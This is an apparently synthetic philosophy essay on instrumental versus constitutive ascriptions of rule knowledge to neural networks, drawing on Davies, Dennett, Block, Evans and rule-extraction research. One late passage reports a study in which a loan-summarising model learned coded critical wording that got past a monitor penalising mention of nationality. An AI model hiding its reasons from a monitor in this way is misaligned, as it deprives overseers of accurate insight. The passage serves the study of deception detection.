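# Whether a neural network knows a rule or only behaves as if it did: instrumental and constitutive ascriptions

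## What it means to say that a network knows a rule

A neural network is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Researchers often say that a network "knows" the rule for adding numbers, making a verb agree with its subject, or deciding which moves are legal in a board game. This can be a modest claim about what the network outputs or a much stronger claim about how it produces that output, and speakers often don't say which they mean.

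GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, came close to giving the right answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 100% accuracy in tests of two-digit addition when the prompt contained a few solved examples, and 80.2% for three-digit addition. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but the old result is a simple example. What would it mean to say that GPT-3 knew the rule for addition?

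One rule the network might have known is the method children learn at school. They add the units digits, write down the last digit of the total, and carry a 1 if the total is ten or more. Then they add the tens digits and the carry. In symbols, for the numbers 10a + b and 10c + d, the units digit of the answer is (b + d) mod 10, the carry k is 1 if b + d ≥ 10 and 0 otherwise, and the digits in front are those of a + c + k. For 15 + 85, the units digits add up to 10, so the last digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, which gives 100. Counting up from 15 in 85 steps also gives 100, and so does looking up the pair in a printed table. These procedures are extensionally equivalent over two-digit numbers, meaning that they give the same output for every input, so one would expect a perfect score from any of them.

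### What a trained network consists of

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", in which every connection has a numerical weight. A node multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. So if a network has acquired anything like the carrying rule, the rule must lie in the weights, and its operation on 15 + 85 must show up in the activations for that sum.

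Finding a rule inside a network is hard because networks use distributed representations. A pattern of activation across many nodes stands for a feature of the input, and the same nodes take part in many such patterns. The file of weights is a long list of numbers, with no entry for a rule such as carrying digits in addition.

GPT-3 and most other language models are transformers, which work on tokens: words or pieces of words and numbers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, in proportions that depend on the context, and a block of nodes then processes the result. When the input is "15 + 85 =", attention carries information about both numbers to the place where the answer must appear. The final output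 is a probability for every possible next token. To produce a longer text, the program adds a likely token to the input and runs the network again.

Training a language model favours weights that make the right next token probable. Those weights might store answers, implement a mechanism for carrying digits in addition, or do something messier than either, and only examining the trained network can settle which. The argument that a language model cannot know a rule because it only predicts tokens confuses the objective that shaped the model with a complete description of what the model does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy.

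Expert systems, an older kind of AI, raise no puzzle about whether they have a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) gives the example of Cyc, whose builders gave it a base of written rules and statements. To answer a question, a system of this kind retrieves the relevant entry and applies it. When asked for the capital of France, it returns "Paris" because it holds the statement that Paris is the capital of France. If anyone doubts that the system has a rule, its builders can point to the line where it is written.

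### Conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge

A system could fall between a file of weights and a base of written rules, and the philosopher Martin Davies developed an account of this intermediate case around 1990. Budding applies his account to language models and distinguishes three grades of knowing a rule. Calculators that all add two-digit numbers without error can illustrate these grades.

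The weakest grade is conformity. A system conforms to a rule when its outputs match those the rule prescribes, whatever produces them. A calculator that only looks up answers in a table of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers conforms perfectly to the carrying rule, though no part of it carries. A system can also conform to several rules at once. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. If all the cats have pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network conforms both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils.

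A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not written down in it, but an internal causal structure corresponding to the rule produces the behaviour. The standard illustration is an ordinary pocket calculator, which Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett observed that a calculator gives correct answers without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because its circuitry performs the addition. Davies's standard is stricter than Dennett's example alone suggests, since it requires a causal common factor, meaning one internal state or mechanism that helps to produce the output in every case that falls under the pattern. A calculator would meet this standard for the carrying rule if a single component generated the carry in every sum whose units reach ten.

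A system has explicit knowledge of a rule when it holds a representation of the rule itself and consults it when it acts, as Cyc does. For addition, this could be a program that stores the school method as a list of written instructions, then reads and follows them for each sum.

Altering the machines shows how they differ. Deleting one entry from the table spoils one sum. Disabling the carry component in the pocket calculator spoils 3,645 of the 8,100 sums, exactly those in which the units digits add up to ten or more, and makes each answer too small by ten. In the third machine, editing a line of text can produce the same pattern of errors without changing the machinery that reads it.

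Spitzer counts the entries of a lookup table as explicit representations because the device uses them as such. That is right, but each entry represents an individual sum, so the table-driven calculator has explicit knowledge of 8,100 facts and merely conforms to the rule for carrying. A system has a grade of knowledge only in relation to a particular rule, and a claim that leaves the rule vague does not attribute a definite grade.

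The border between tacit and explicit knowledge is less sharp than these examples make it look. Budding considers drawing it by how much interpretive work an observer must do to find the rule. By that test, a network that had learned subject–verb agreement would have tacit knowledge, since researchers would need special tools to locate it. But Budding also considers drawing the line by whether an interpretable description of the encoded rule is possible in principle, and then the very same network would have explicit knowledge. It is safer to go by use, and to ask whether the system consults a stored statement of the rule. Ordinary networks do not seem to, and the serious dispute about them is whether they get beyond conformity to tacit knowledge. (A language model that can recite the school method complicates matters, since reciting a rule and adding by it may be separate processes.)

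### Evidence for the claim and what would make it true

Davies (1989) separated two questions that are easily confused: what evidence would support the claim that a system knows a rule, and what would make that claim true. Similarly, a fever supports a diagnosis of infection, but the infection consists in microbes in the body, and a patient can have either without the other.

Research on arithmetic in language models illustrates the gap. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was copying those exact lines, although the search would have missed the same sums in another layout. In a more controlled experiment, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a small transformer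 on 12,288 examples, which then reached a mean absolute error of zero on additions that were not among them.

Both findings are evidence against a store of memorised answers. They are much weaker evidence that either network carries digits, since other general methods, or a sufficiently rich mixture of partial ones, could pass the same tests. Good answers can be misleading, as *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) shows in a study of how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that performs well to learn general rules, but they report that Gemma-2-2b had not. Their expectation was reasonable, so success at a task can be real evidence for a rule even when the model turns out not to have learned it.

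Cognitive scientists frame this problem as the distinction between performance and competence. Millière and Buckner treat a system's performance as defeasible evidence of its competence. A network may succeed without the competence because test items leaked into its training data, or because some superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may also have the competence but fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

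### The instrumental and the constitutive reading

What a speaker means by saying that a network knows a rule affects how closely the evidence for the claim is related to what would make it true. An instrumental ascription credits a system with a rule because this predicts its behaviour, without implying anything about its inner structure. Someone who says in this sense that GPT-3 knows how to add two-digit numbers is in effect predicting that its next answer will be the correct sum. The same prediction for three-digit numbers would have been wrong about one time in five. But as long as the predictions are correct, nothing that an engineer finds in the weights can refute the claim, even if the network is only looking up answers in a table. On this reading, the evidence and what makes the claim true are closely related, because the evidence is a sample of the network's behaviour and the truth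 of the claim depends on the wider pattern of that behaviour, including the answers to sums that nobody has tried.

In a constitutive ascription, a speaker says that a system knows a rule because it has the internal structure that constitutes knowing it. A speaker who says this of GPT-3 and the carrying rule is claiming that something inside GPT-3 implements the rule. Perfect answers would support this claim but wouldn't make it true, and a discovery about the weights could refute it even if the answers stayed perfect.

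The main reason to make the stronger, constitutive claim is that it supports more predictions. Budding points out that attributing tacit knowledge to a system can let us predict the effects of targeted changes inside it, which a description of its outputs cannot. A researcher who has located a carry mechanism can predict that disabling it will leave the answer to 15 + 82 unchanged but make the network answer 90 for 15 + 85. The researcher also has a reason, though no guarantee, to expect the network to carry correctly in sums that no test has covered. A user who only wants right answers to the kind of sum already tested doesn't need these predictions, so the instrumental claim is the sensible one for that user.

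The two readings cut across a wider dispute about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist position, on which talk of a model's beliefs is a useful pretence, and an approach close to interpretationism, on which such talk is literally warranted if it best explains the model's behaviour. The two positions disagree about whether such talk is literally true, but neither requires looking inside the network, so a supporter of either could accept an instrumental ascription. Representationalists look inside the network for states that carry information and guide its output. This is similar to what a constitutive ascription requires, although a belief is much more than a rule for carrying.

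### A different use of the word "instrumental"

Much of the recent discussion uses the phrase "instrumental knowledge", which is easily misunderstood. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, use it for the ability to perform tasks across relevant domains, a kind of knowledge they grant to language models. They suggest that a model acquires it by inferring the task from the text and adjusting its predictions to fit. For instance, "TL;DR" signals that a summary should follow. They contrast this with people's "worldly" knowledge, which draws on an internal model of objects, places and other agents.

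Yildirim and Paul give an example of how a network might behave as if it knew a rule without knowing it. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may be comparing how plausible the phrases are, based on how their words tend to occur together. That would work for common wordings but not for rare ones.

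So their phrase names a kind of knowledge and is independent of "instrumental ascription," which describes how a claim about knowledge is meant. Their proposal even includes the hypothesis that the network internally conditions its activations on the structure of the task. Asserting this of a particular model would be a constitutive claim.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson's reply, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), rejects the whole project, mainly on the grounds that language models are tools. A map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also argue that prediction does not amount to understanding. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall can learn that green follows red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them. Finally, they object to the phrase "instrumental knowledge", because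 psychologists already use it for what an animal or a person learns about the effects of its own actions.

If Goddu and colleagues are right, "the network knows how to add" is never literally true. Budding acknowledges a related worry about the word "knows", since a state of tacit knowledge may lack the concepts that people normally need in order to know something. But the objection doesn't settle most of the present question. A pocket calculator is a tool, like an abacus, and it still either has a single component for carrying or does not. A reader who agrees with Goddu and colleagues can replace "knows the rule" with "contains a mechanism that implements the rule" and ask for the same evidence.

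### The order in which to judge a claim

Before judging whether a network knows a rule, we need to specify the rule, the range of inputs, and what we mean by "knows". "It can add" is too vague to test. "It carries correctly in all two-digit sums" is a claim about conformity to the rule, while "one internal mechanism produces the carry in all of them" is a constitutive claim.

The next step is to test the network's behaviour, especially on inputs where rival rules would give different answers. A network that never carried would still get 15 + 82 right, so that sum is a poor test of carrying. An instrumental ascription requires no further inquiry.

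A constitutive ascription requires researchers to look for an internal cause of the network's answers. For addition, they may train a small model, called a probe, to read the carry from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Millière and Buckner stress that this evidence is only correlational and that the network may not use the information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Even if the carry passes this test, it is only one step in an addition, so researchers still have to match the whole computation, from the digits in the prompt to the digits in the answer, to an algorithm. Even then, a different algorithm might fit the same measurements equally well.

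## Ascribing a rule because it predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the instrumental reading its best-known defence. His *True Believers* (1981) describes a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. To predict a chess computer's move, one assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and then looks for good moves. Usually only a handful of the legal moves are worth considering, so the prediction is rough but takes little work.

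Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two more laborious methods. In the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. For example, anyone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict that it will ring then without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional stance requires even less knowledge of the mechanism.

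A rule ascribed to a network because it predicts should predict answers that were not used to choose it, since it is easy to fit a rule to answers already known. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that is said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. We already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so ascribing them gives us no new predictive power. Similarly, a researcher who collects a network's answers and then devises a rule to match them has not yet predicted anything.

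### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example of a useful ascription comes from computer chess. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reports that the program contained no explicit statement of this aim; the tendency emerged from computations about other things.

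Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes this passage and offers two possible explanations for the tendency. The program may consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, and good opponents might exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

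Cummins also imagines a program that executes an instruction to bring the queen out early without representing that instruction. He denies that even this program believes it should bring the queen out early. A rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule about stretching. For Cummins, a system believes or knows something only if it holds a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. This standard is stricter than the one for tacit knowledge, which an executed instruction might meet.

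Against strong opponents, the designer's remark predicts the behavior of all these programs equally well. But it could fail for the program with poor tactics when a weak opponent doesn't exploit them. To remove the habit, a programmer would have to change the scoring in one program, improve the tactics in another and delete the instruction in a third.

### A useful device, a fiction or a truth

Philosophers have taken such remarks in three ways that are easily confused. A strict instrumentalist regards "it thinks it should get its queen out early" as a tool for making predictions that is neither true nor false. A fictionalist regards it as a false statement that is worth pretending to believe. An interpretivist holds that it is true, and that its truth consists in the program's behaviour being reliably predictable in this way.

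Dennett's *True Believers* defends the interpretivist view that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". But his other writings help to explain the confusion. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging interpretivist consensus. According to that sketch, there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but talk of them is "practically indispensable", which sounds more like fictionalism. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which one of his critics considered useful fictions and another considered real. Dennett ends that article by declining to say whether his view is a kind of instrumentalism or realism.

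All three views allow the same predictions, but they differ over Davies's question of what would make the claim true. The question doesn't arise for the strict instrumentalist, who treats the claim as a device for prediction, which is not the kind of thing that can be true. The fictionalist calls the claim false, and so must have in mind some standard that the system fails to meet. For the interpretivist, the pattern in the behaviour is enough to make the claim true.

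So interpretivism is itself a position on what knowing a rule consists in, and nobody can adopt it as a way of staying neutral. It denies that inner structure matters as firmly as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires it. An interpretivist about rules has to accept that a calculator which only looks up sums in a table knows how to add, whereas a fictionalist can say that it merely behaves as if it did. (The interpretivist's claim still counts as an instrumental ascription in the sense used here, because it implies nothing about what is inside.)

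Dennett argues that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. This is his reply to the objection that knowledge would then depend only on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they do not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who computed every activation in a network could predict the output "100" without noticing that networks with quite different weights would give the same answer.

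Dennett distinguishes this pattern in behaviour from a second one, a matching structure inside the brain. He thinks the first is beyond serious doubt and the second is a plausible hypothesis that might turn out false. In *Real Patterns* he adds that a rule of thought need not be explicitly represented, just as a bird's wing does not explicitly represent the principles of aerodynamics. Someone who accepts this has good reason to call a rule real, but no reason to expect a component that corresponds to it.

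### Counting what a rule saves

*Real Patterns* also offers a way to measure how much we gain by using a description. Dennett prints six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program produced them by drawing five black bars and adding different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, a description of the bars plus a list of the dots that depart from it takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

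The same count works for addition. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. Their sums run from 0 to 198, so there are 199 possible answers, and specifying one takes log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6 bits. A full table of the answers therefore needs about 76,000 bits.

If a network gets 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong, we can record its outputs exactly by stating the rule of addition and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits to identify the pair and another 7.6 bits to give the network's answer, or about 20.9 bits. The list takes 200 × 20.9 ≈ 4,200 bits, and the statement of the rule adds a short length that does not grow with the number of sums. The total is roughly an eighteenth of the table's size. With this simple way of listing exceptions, the rule would save space until the network made about 3,650 errors.

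Suppose further that the 200 errors are exactly the sums in which both units digits are 8 or both are 9, and that the answer is always ten too small. One extra clause, "do not carry in these cases", can then replace the list of errors. Dennett describes a similar situation with two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and bets on a more complicated pattern. Both can get rich, and Dennett considers both patterns real. Which one to use depends on how much mistakes matter and how much calculation the predictor can do. Dennett also allows that two descriptions may disagree about important cases when nothing deeper settles which is correct, and he connects this possibility with W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate.

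*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) disputes Dennett's broader assumption that scientific models are compressed records of detailed behaviour, arguing that the practice of data science complicates it. The dispute does not affect the addition example, because the rule and its exceptions together reproduce every output.

But the count measures only outputs, so a printed table with 200 misprints would compress to the same 4,200 bits. Dennett makes a related point with another set of pictures, in which the program produces similar bars by a different process. It scatters dots in blurred clusters and then repeatedly sharpens the contrast. He argues that it can be rational to ignore even good evidence about which process produced a picture and use the simplest description. That is sensible for someone who only wants to transmit the picture, but it would be poor advice for someone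 who has to modify the program.

### Rules that engineers extract from networks

Engineers have made instrumental ascriptions of this kind since at least the 1990s, under the name of rule extraction. They look for if-then rules that a person can read and that match what a trained network does. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, trained a small network on the movements of a robot arm with five joints. Some joint positions were safe, and others would have driven the arm into the table it stood on. He wanted rules that described which positions were safe according to the network.

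Thrun's method can prove that a rule holds for every input in a region, including untested ones. To check the rule "all positions in this region are safe", it assumes that some position in the region makes the network output "unsafe". It gives each node a range of possible activations and uses the weights to narrow these ranges, working forwards and backwards through the layers. If the ranges are inconsistent, no such position exists and the rule is correct. One rule he obtained this way needed only an upper limit on the angles of two joints, and it covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

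Engineers commonly grade extracted rules by their fidelity, the proportion of inputs for which the rules and the network give the same output. Accuracy instead compares outputs with the truth. For the network that fails to carry when both units digits are 8 or 9, ordinary addition has a fidelity of 98%. Addition with the extra clause has a fidelity of 100%, although it is less accurate.

Thrun's rules always match the network's output where they apply, but they don't cover every position. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the possible positions and the first 100 covered 47.8%. Reaching 84.4% took 10,000 rules, because the rules became very specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. In Dennett's terms, part of the network's behaviour compresses very well and the rest hardly at all. Thrun doubted that compact rules exist for every network, and wrote that networks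 are "their own best description".

Such rules describe the network's inputs and outputs, though they are easily mistaken for a description of its mechanism because the proof uses the weights. Thrun deliberately avoided translating individual nodes into rules, because a single node in a distributed representation rarely has such a clear meaning. The result does not imply that the network computes a limit on two angles and compares the joints with it.

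*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) describes RuleNet, a network that learned to transform strings of four letters. A typical rule might swap the first two letters if the first and third belonged to certain categories. The researchers kept the weights close to settings that correspond to rules of this form, and at intervals moved them to the nearest such setting before resuming training. When a run ended with rules that covered all the training examples, they were almost always the rules that had generated the examples, and in the remaining cases they were equivalent to those rules.

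The rules describe RuleNet's mechanism because the researchers put them there, so ascribing a rule to RuleNet can be a constitutive claim. In four tests with about 5% of the possible examples as training data, RuleNet and an ordinary three-layer network both learned the training examples perfectly. On the remaining examples, RuleNet was right every time and the ordinary network was right between 7% and 35% of the time. Anyone who had ascribed the rules to both networks because of their performance on the training examples would have been badly wrong about the ordinary network.

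### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations at Dennett's intentional level are often good enough for people who want to know whether a machine's decision about them was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, we ask its members for their reasons, such as a belief that the ban is necessary to protect local parks, rather than for brain scans. Zerilli thinks we should presume that the same standard is adequate for a machine that does a human official's job.

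According to Zerilli, a good explanation of this kind is brief and lets us predict further decisions. The predictions help us check that the stated reasons really were at work. He does not think prediction is enough on its own, since we could predict a system's outputs by running a copy of it without understanding them any better. One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Once we know this, we can reject the classification without studying the classifier's weights.

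(Zerilli uses "fidelity" for faithfulness to the way a system computes its output. A set of rules can therefore have high fidelity in the engineers' sense and low fidelity in his.)

A harder case is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that cites race might predict the scores well even though race is not an input. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still considers it valuable. That seems right for a defendant who wants to show that the scores disadvantage a group, but the explanation would mislead an engineer who tried to solve the problem by removing race from the inputs.

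Zerilli accepts that some purposes require a deeper account, including controlling a system, improving it and repairing malfunctions. Sometimes the missing knowledge is about the world. In his example, a system associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Knowing this association lets us predict the system's recommendations, but a doctor also needs to know that patients with asthma probably recovered more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

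### Block's table of conversations

The main objection to interpretivism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to a fixed length. Its builders have stored every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the words exchanged so far and types the next line. We could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's, but Block held that the machine would have no intelligence at all. If he is right, intelligence cannot consist in being predictable in this way. The objection does not apply to strict instrumentalists or fictionalists, because they do not claim that intelligence consists in predictability.

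A common reply is that no such machine could exist. If a conversation has 100 points with ten sensible ways to continue at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. More generally, Dennett argues in *True Believers* that a system's internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude when designers make it handle slightly more inputs or words. The brain is finite yet copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, so he infers that it must rely on some compact and extendable principles.

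This is a good argument that wide-ranging success is evidence of something more economical than a table. It is a weaker defence of interpretivism, because Block only needs the machine to be conceivable. An interpretivist could reply that the machine would be intelligent if it existed, or could require that a system produce its behaviour with modest resources. But that requirement is a condition on what happens inside the system, so an interpretivist who adds it no longer believes that predictability alone is enough.

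For narrow skills, a network's limited size does not rule out a lookup table. A table of two-digit sums takes up less than 10 kilobytes, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. But there are about 10⁸⁰ ordered pairs of 40-digit numbers, so a network that reliably added them could not be using a complete table of answers. It might still add column by column using a small table of single-digit sums, as many people do.

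### Where prediction is enough

A rule that has predicted a network's outputs well so far is enough for forecasting familiar cases, meaning cases from the same range and in a similar mix. Suppose a shop adds prices with a network that fails to carry when both units digits are 8 or both are 9. The network is right on 98% of all 10,000 possible pairs, but if every price in the shop ends in 9, it will get the total of any two items wrong. A fidelity score applies only to a particular mix of inputs, so anyone who relies on it should check that the mix hasn't changed.

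Predictions for inputs outside the tested range are riskier still, as the drop in GPT-3's score from two-digit to three-digit sums illustrates. Many rules give the same answers on all the sums tested so far but different answers elsewhere; Saul Kripke's invented function "quus" is the famous example. We cannot infer from ordinary addition's success on the tested sums which of these rules will predict the next answer.

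Ascribing a rule also does little to predict how a network will behave after it is damaged or repaired. Dennett acknowledges that we have to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do. Likewise, we can't predict from "it knows how to add" what a network will do after an engineer deletes a tenth of its weights. The engineer might fix the failure to carry, without understanding its cause, by training the network on more of the sums it gets wrong. But without knowing which weights are responsible, the engineer can't predict what else the extra training will change.

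### The stance and language models

Dennett's stance is now a standard reference in disputes about language models. Some recent authors keep his test but reject his account of what it shows. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and goals if doing so explains their behaviour well. But he thinks it is too interpretivist to say that agency consists in being explicable in this way. He compares the stance's success to a driving licence, which indicates an ability to drive but does not constitute it.

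List's version deals more easily with Block's machine. A mindless machine that was perfectly predictable from the intentional stance would refute interpretivism, but for List it would be a case where normally good evidence misleads, as a driving licence does when its holder has forgotten how to drive. The drawback is that predictive success is no longer conclusive, and its strength as evidence depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. It is fairly weak evidence that a network knows the rule for two-digit addition, because a lookup table could produce the same answers.

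Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose in *Deflating Deflationism* that we ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models unless there is a specific reason not to. They are more cautious about ascribing consciousness. One reason they mention for their proposal is Dennett's view that predictive power is enough to justify an ascription.

Grzankowski and colleagues also examine what should count against the default. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers or cheated. Critics of language models often reason this way when a model fails a slightly altered task. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the reasoning in principle but, like Millière and Buckner, allow that some failures have nothing to do with the ability being tested. For instance, models have had trouble counting the letters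 in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few larger chunks rather than letter by letter. The same caution should apply to a network that fails when a sum is laid out in an unfamiliar way.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are more sceptical. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they point out that testing a detector of strategic deception requires clear examples of such deception. Labelling an example requires saying what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer.

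They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Both descriptions predict the whining, but they predict different behaviour when the owner is visibly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining anyway is probably acting out of habit.

Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in an experiment with a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal information or a reflex instilled by training, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which. Smith and colleagues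 recommend placing models in closely related situations designed to change their beliefs, and measuring whether their actions also change. One such test would be to tell the loan model that there is no monitor. If it was hiding its reasons from the monitor, it might mention nationality openly, whereas a reflex should produce the same critical language as before.

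## Ascribing a rule because the network contains it

On the constitutive reading, a network knows a rule because something inside it has the rule's structure. This reading comes from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language knows its grammar, including rules that only a linguist could state. English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are missing" and notice a mistake if "are" is replaced with "is". On Chomsky's view, they have a rule that makes the verb agree with the main noun of the subject, "keys", even when another noun is closer to the verb. Most of them would struggle to state the rule, so philosophers call this knowledge tacit.

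One objection is that the rule may only describe what speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations of physics correctly describe the cyclist's movements, but nobody needs to know the equations to stay upright. The usual reply is that speakers understand countless sentences they have never met, and the best explanation is that they work out the meaning from the words and how they fit together. This is a reason to think that something inside speakers corresponds to rules, but it doesn't establish which rules.

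### Two grammars that fit the same speakers

Quine used this gap to pose a challenge in 1970. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and reliant on Latin, the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they permit exactly the same sentences, and the pupils all end up sounding alike. Quine concluded that both grammars fit the behaviour of all the pupils, but each guides only half of them.

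We can tell which grammar guides a Danish pupil by asking which one the pupil learned. This test doesn't work for Chomsky's speakers, who picked up English as small children and can't recite any grammar. If two grammars agree about every sentence, it is unclear what could make it true that one guides a speaker and the other merely fits the speaker's behavior. More evidence about which sentences the speaker accepts will not help, since both grammars predict the same answers. A network that adds correctly raises the same difficulty, because its weights contain no written rule and several procedures would give the same sums.

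Jerry Fodor had proposed an answer of sorts in 1968, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose a machine simulates a person's shoe-tying as well as possible by following a series of instructions. Fodor inferred that the person tacitly knows those instructions, on the principle that like effects have like causes. If only the finished output counts as the effect, the principle is too weak to meet Quine's challenge, because two machines can produce the same sums when one adds by carrying and the other by counting. But the counting machine would take longer when it had more steps to count, and a fault would spoil different sums in each machine.

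### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans showed how evidence of this kind could favour one theory over another that fits the same behaviour. Evans's example, which Wright (1986) sets out in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, is a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has 100 sentences. For instance, "Fa" means that John is bald.

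A philosopher could state what the 100 sentences mean by giving each its own axiom, such as that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. A second theory has an axiom for each of the 20 words, such as that "a" denotes John and that a thing satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. It also has a principle of combination, by which a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Together these imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is an axiom in the first theory. The two theories give the same result for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 conforms to both.

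Evans read each theory as a claim about causes. If the list describes how the speaker understands the language, the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the word-by-word theory describes it, the speaker has only 20, one for each word. Understanding any sentence involves two of these states, and each state is involved in understanding the ten sentences that contain its word. The state for "a" is then a causal common factor in understanding every sentence about John.

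The two claims lead to different predictions about damage. Someone with 100 separate states who loses one of them stops understanding one sentence. Someone with a state for each word who loses the one for "a" stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it but still understands the other 90. If they lose the states for both "a" and "F", they stop understanding 19 sentences rather than 20, because "Fa" contains both words.

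Learning should differ too. Suppose we teach someone the ten sentences that contain "a" and the ten that contain "F". That makes 19 sentences, since one contains both, and together they include every word of the language. A learner who acquires a state for each word should then understand the remaining 81 without further teaching, while a learner who acquires a separate state for each sentence should understand none of them. With a network, researchers can also cause the damage themselves by disabling a part, then count how many outputs change.

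Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright disagreed because he thought that the evidence from learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accept. He also found it unclear what makes something one brain state rather than several. This second problem also arises for networks, because an engineer who has a copy of every weight still has to decide which groups of weights to treat as one component.

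### Why the pattern of loss can mislead

Martin Davies devised a case in 1987 to show that the pattern of loss is not enough to establish that a speaker has an axiom. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (Thornton, 2020) recounts it. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences of a language separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. We can picture one nutrient flowing along the rows, one for each name, and the other along the columns, one for each predicate. If the supply to the row for "a", the name for John, fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once. The damage looks just like the loss of an axiom about "a", but the speaker never had such an axiom, only ten cells with a common supply.

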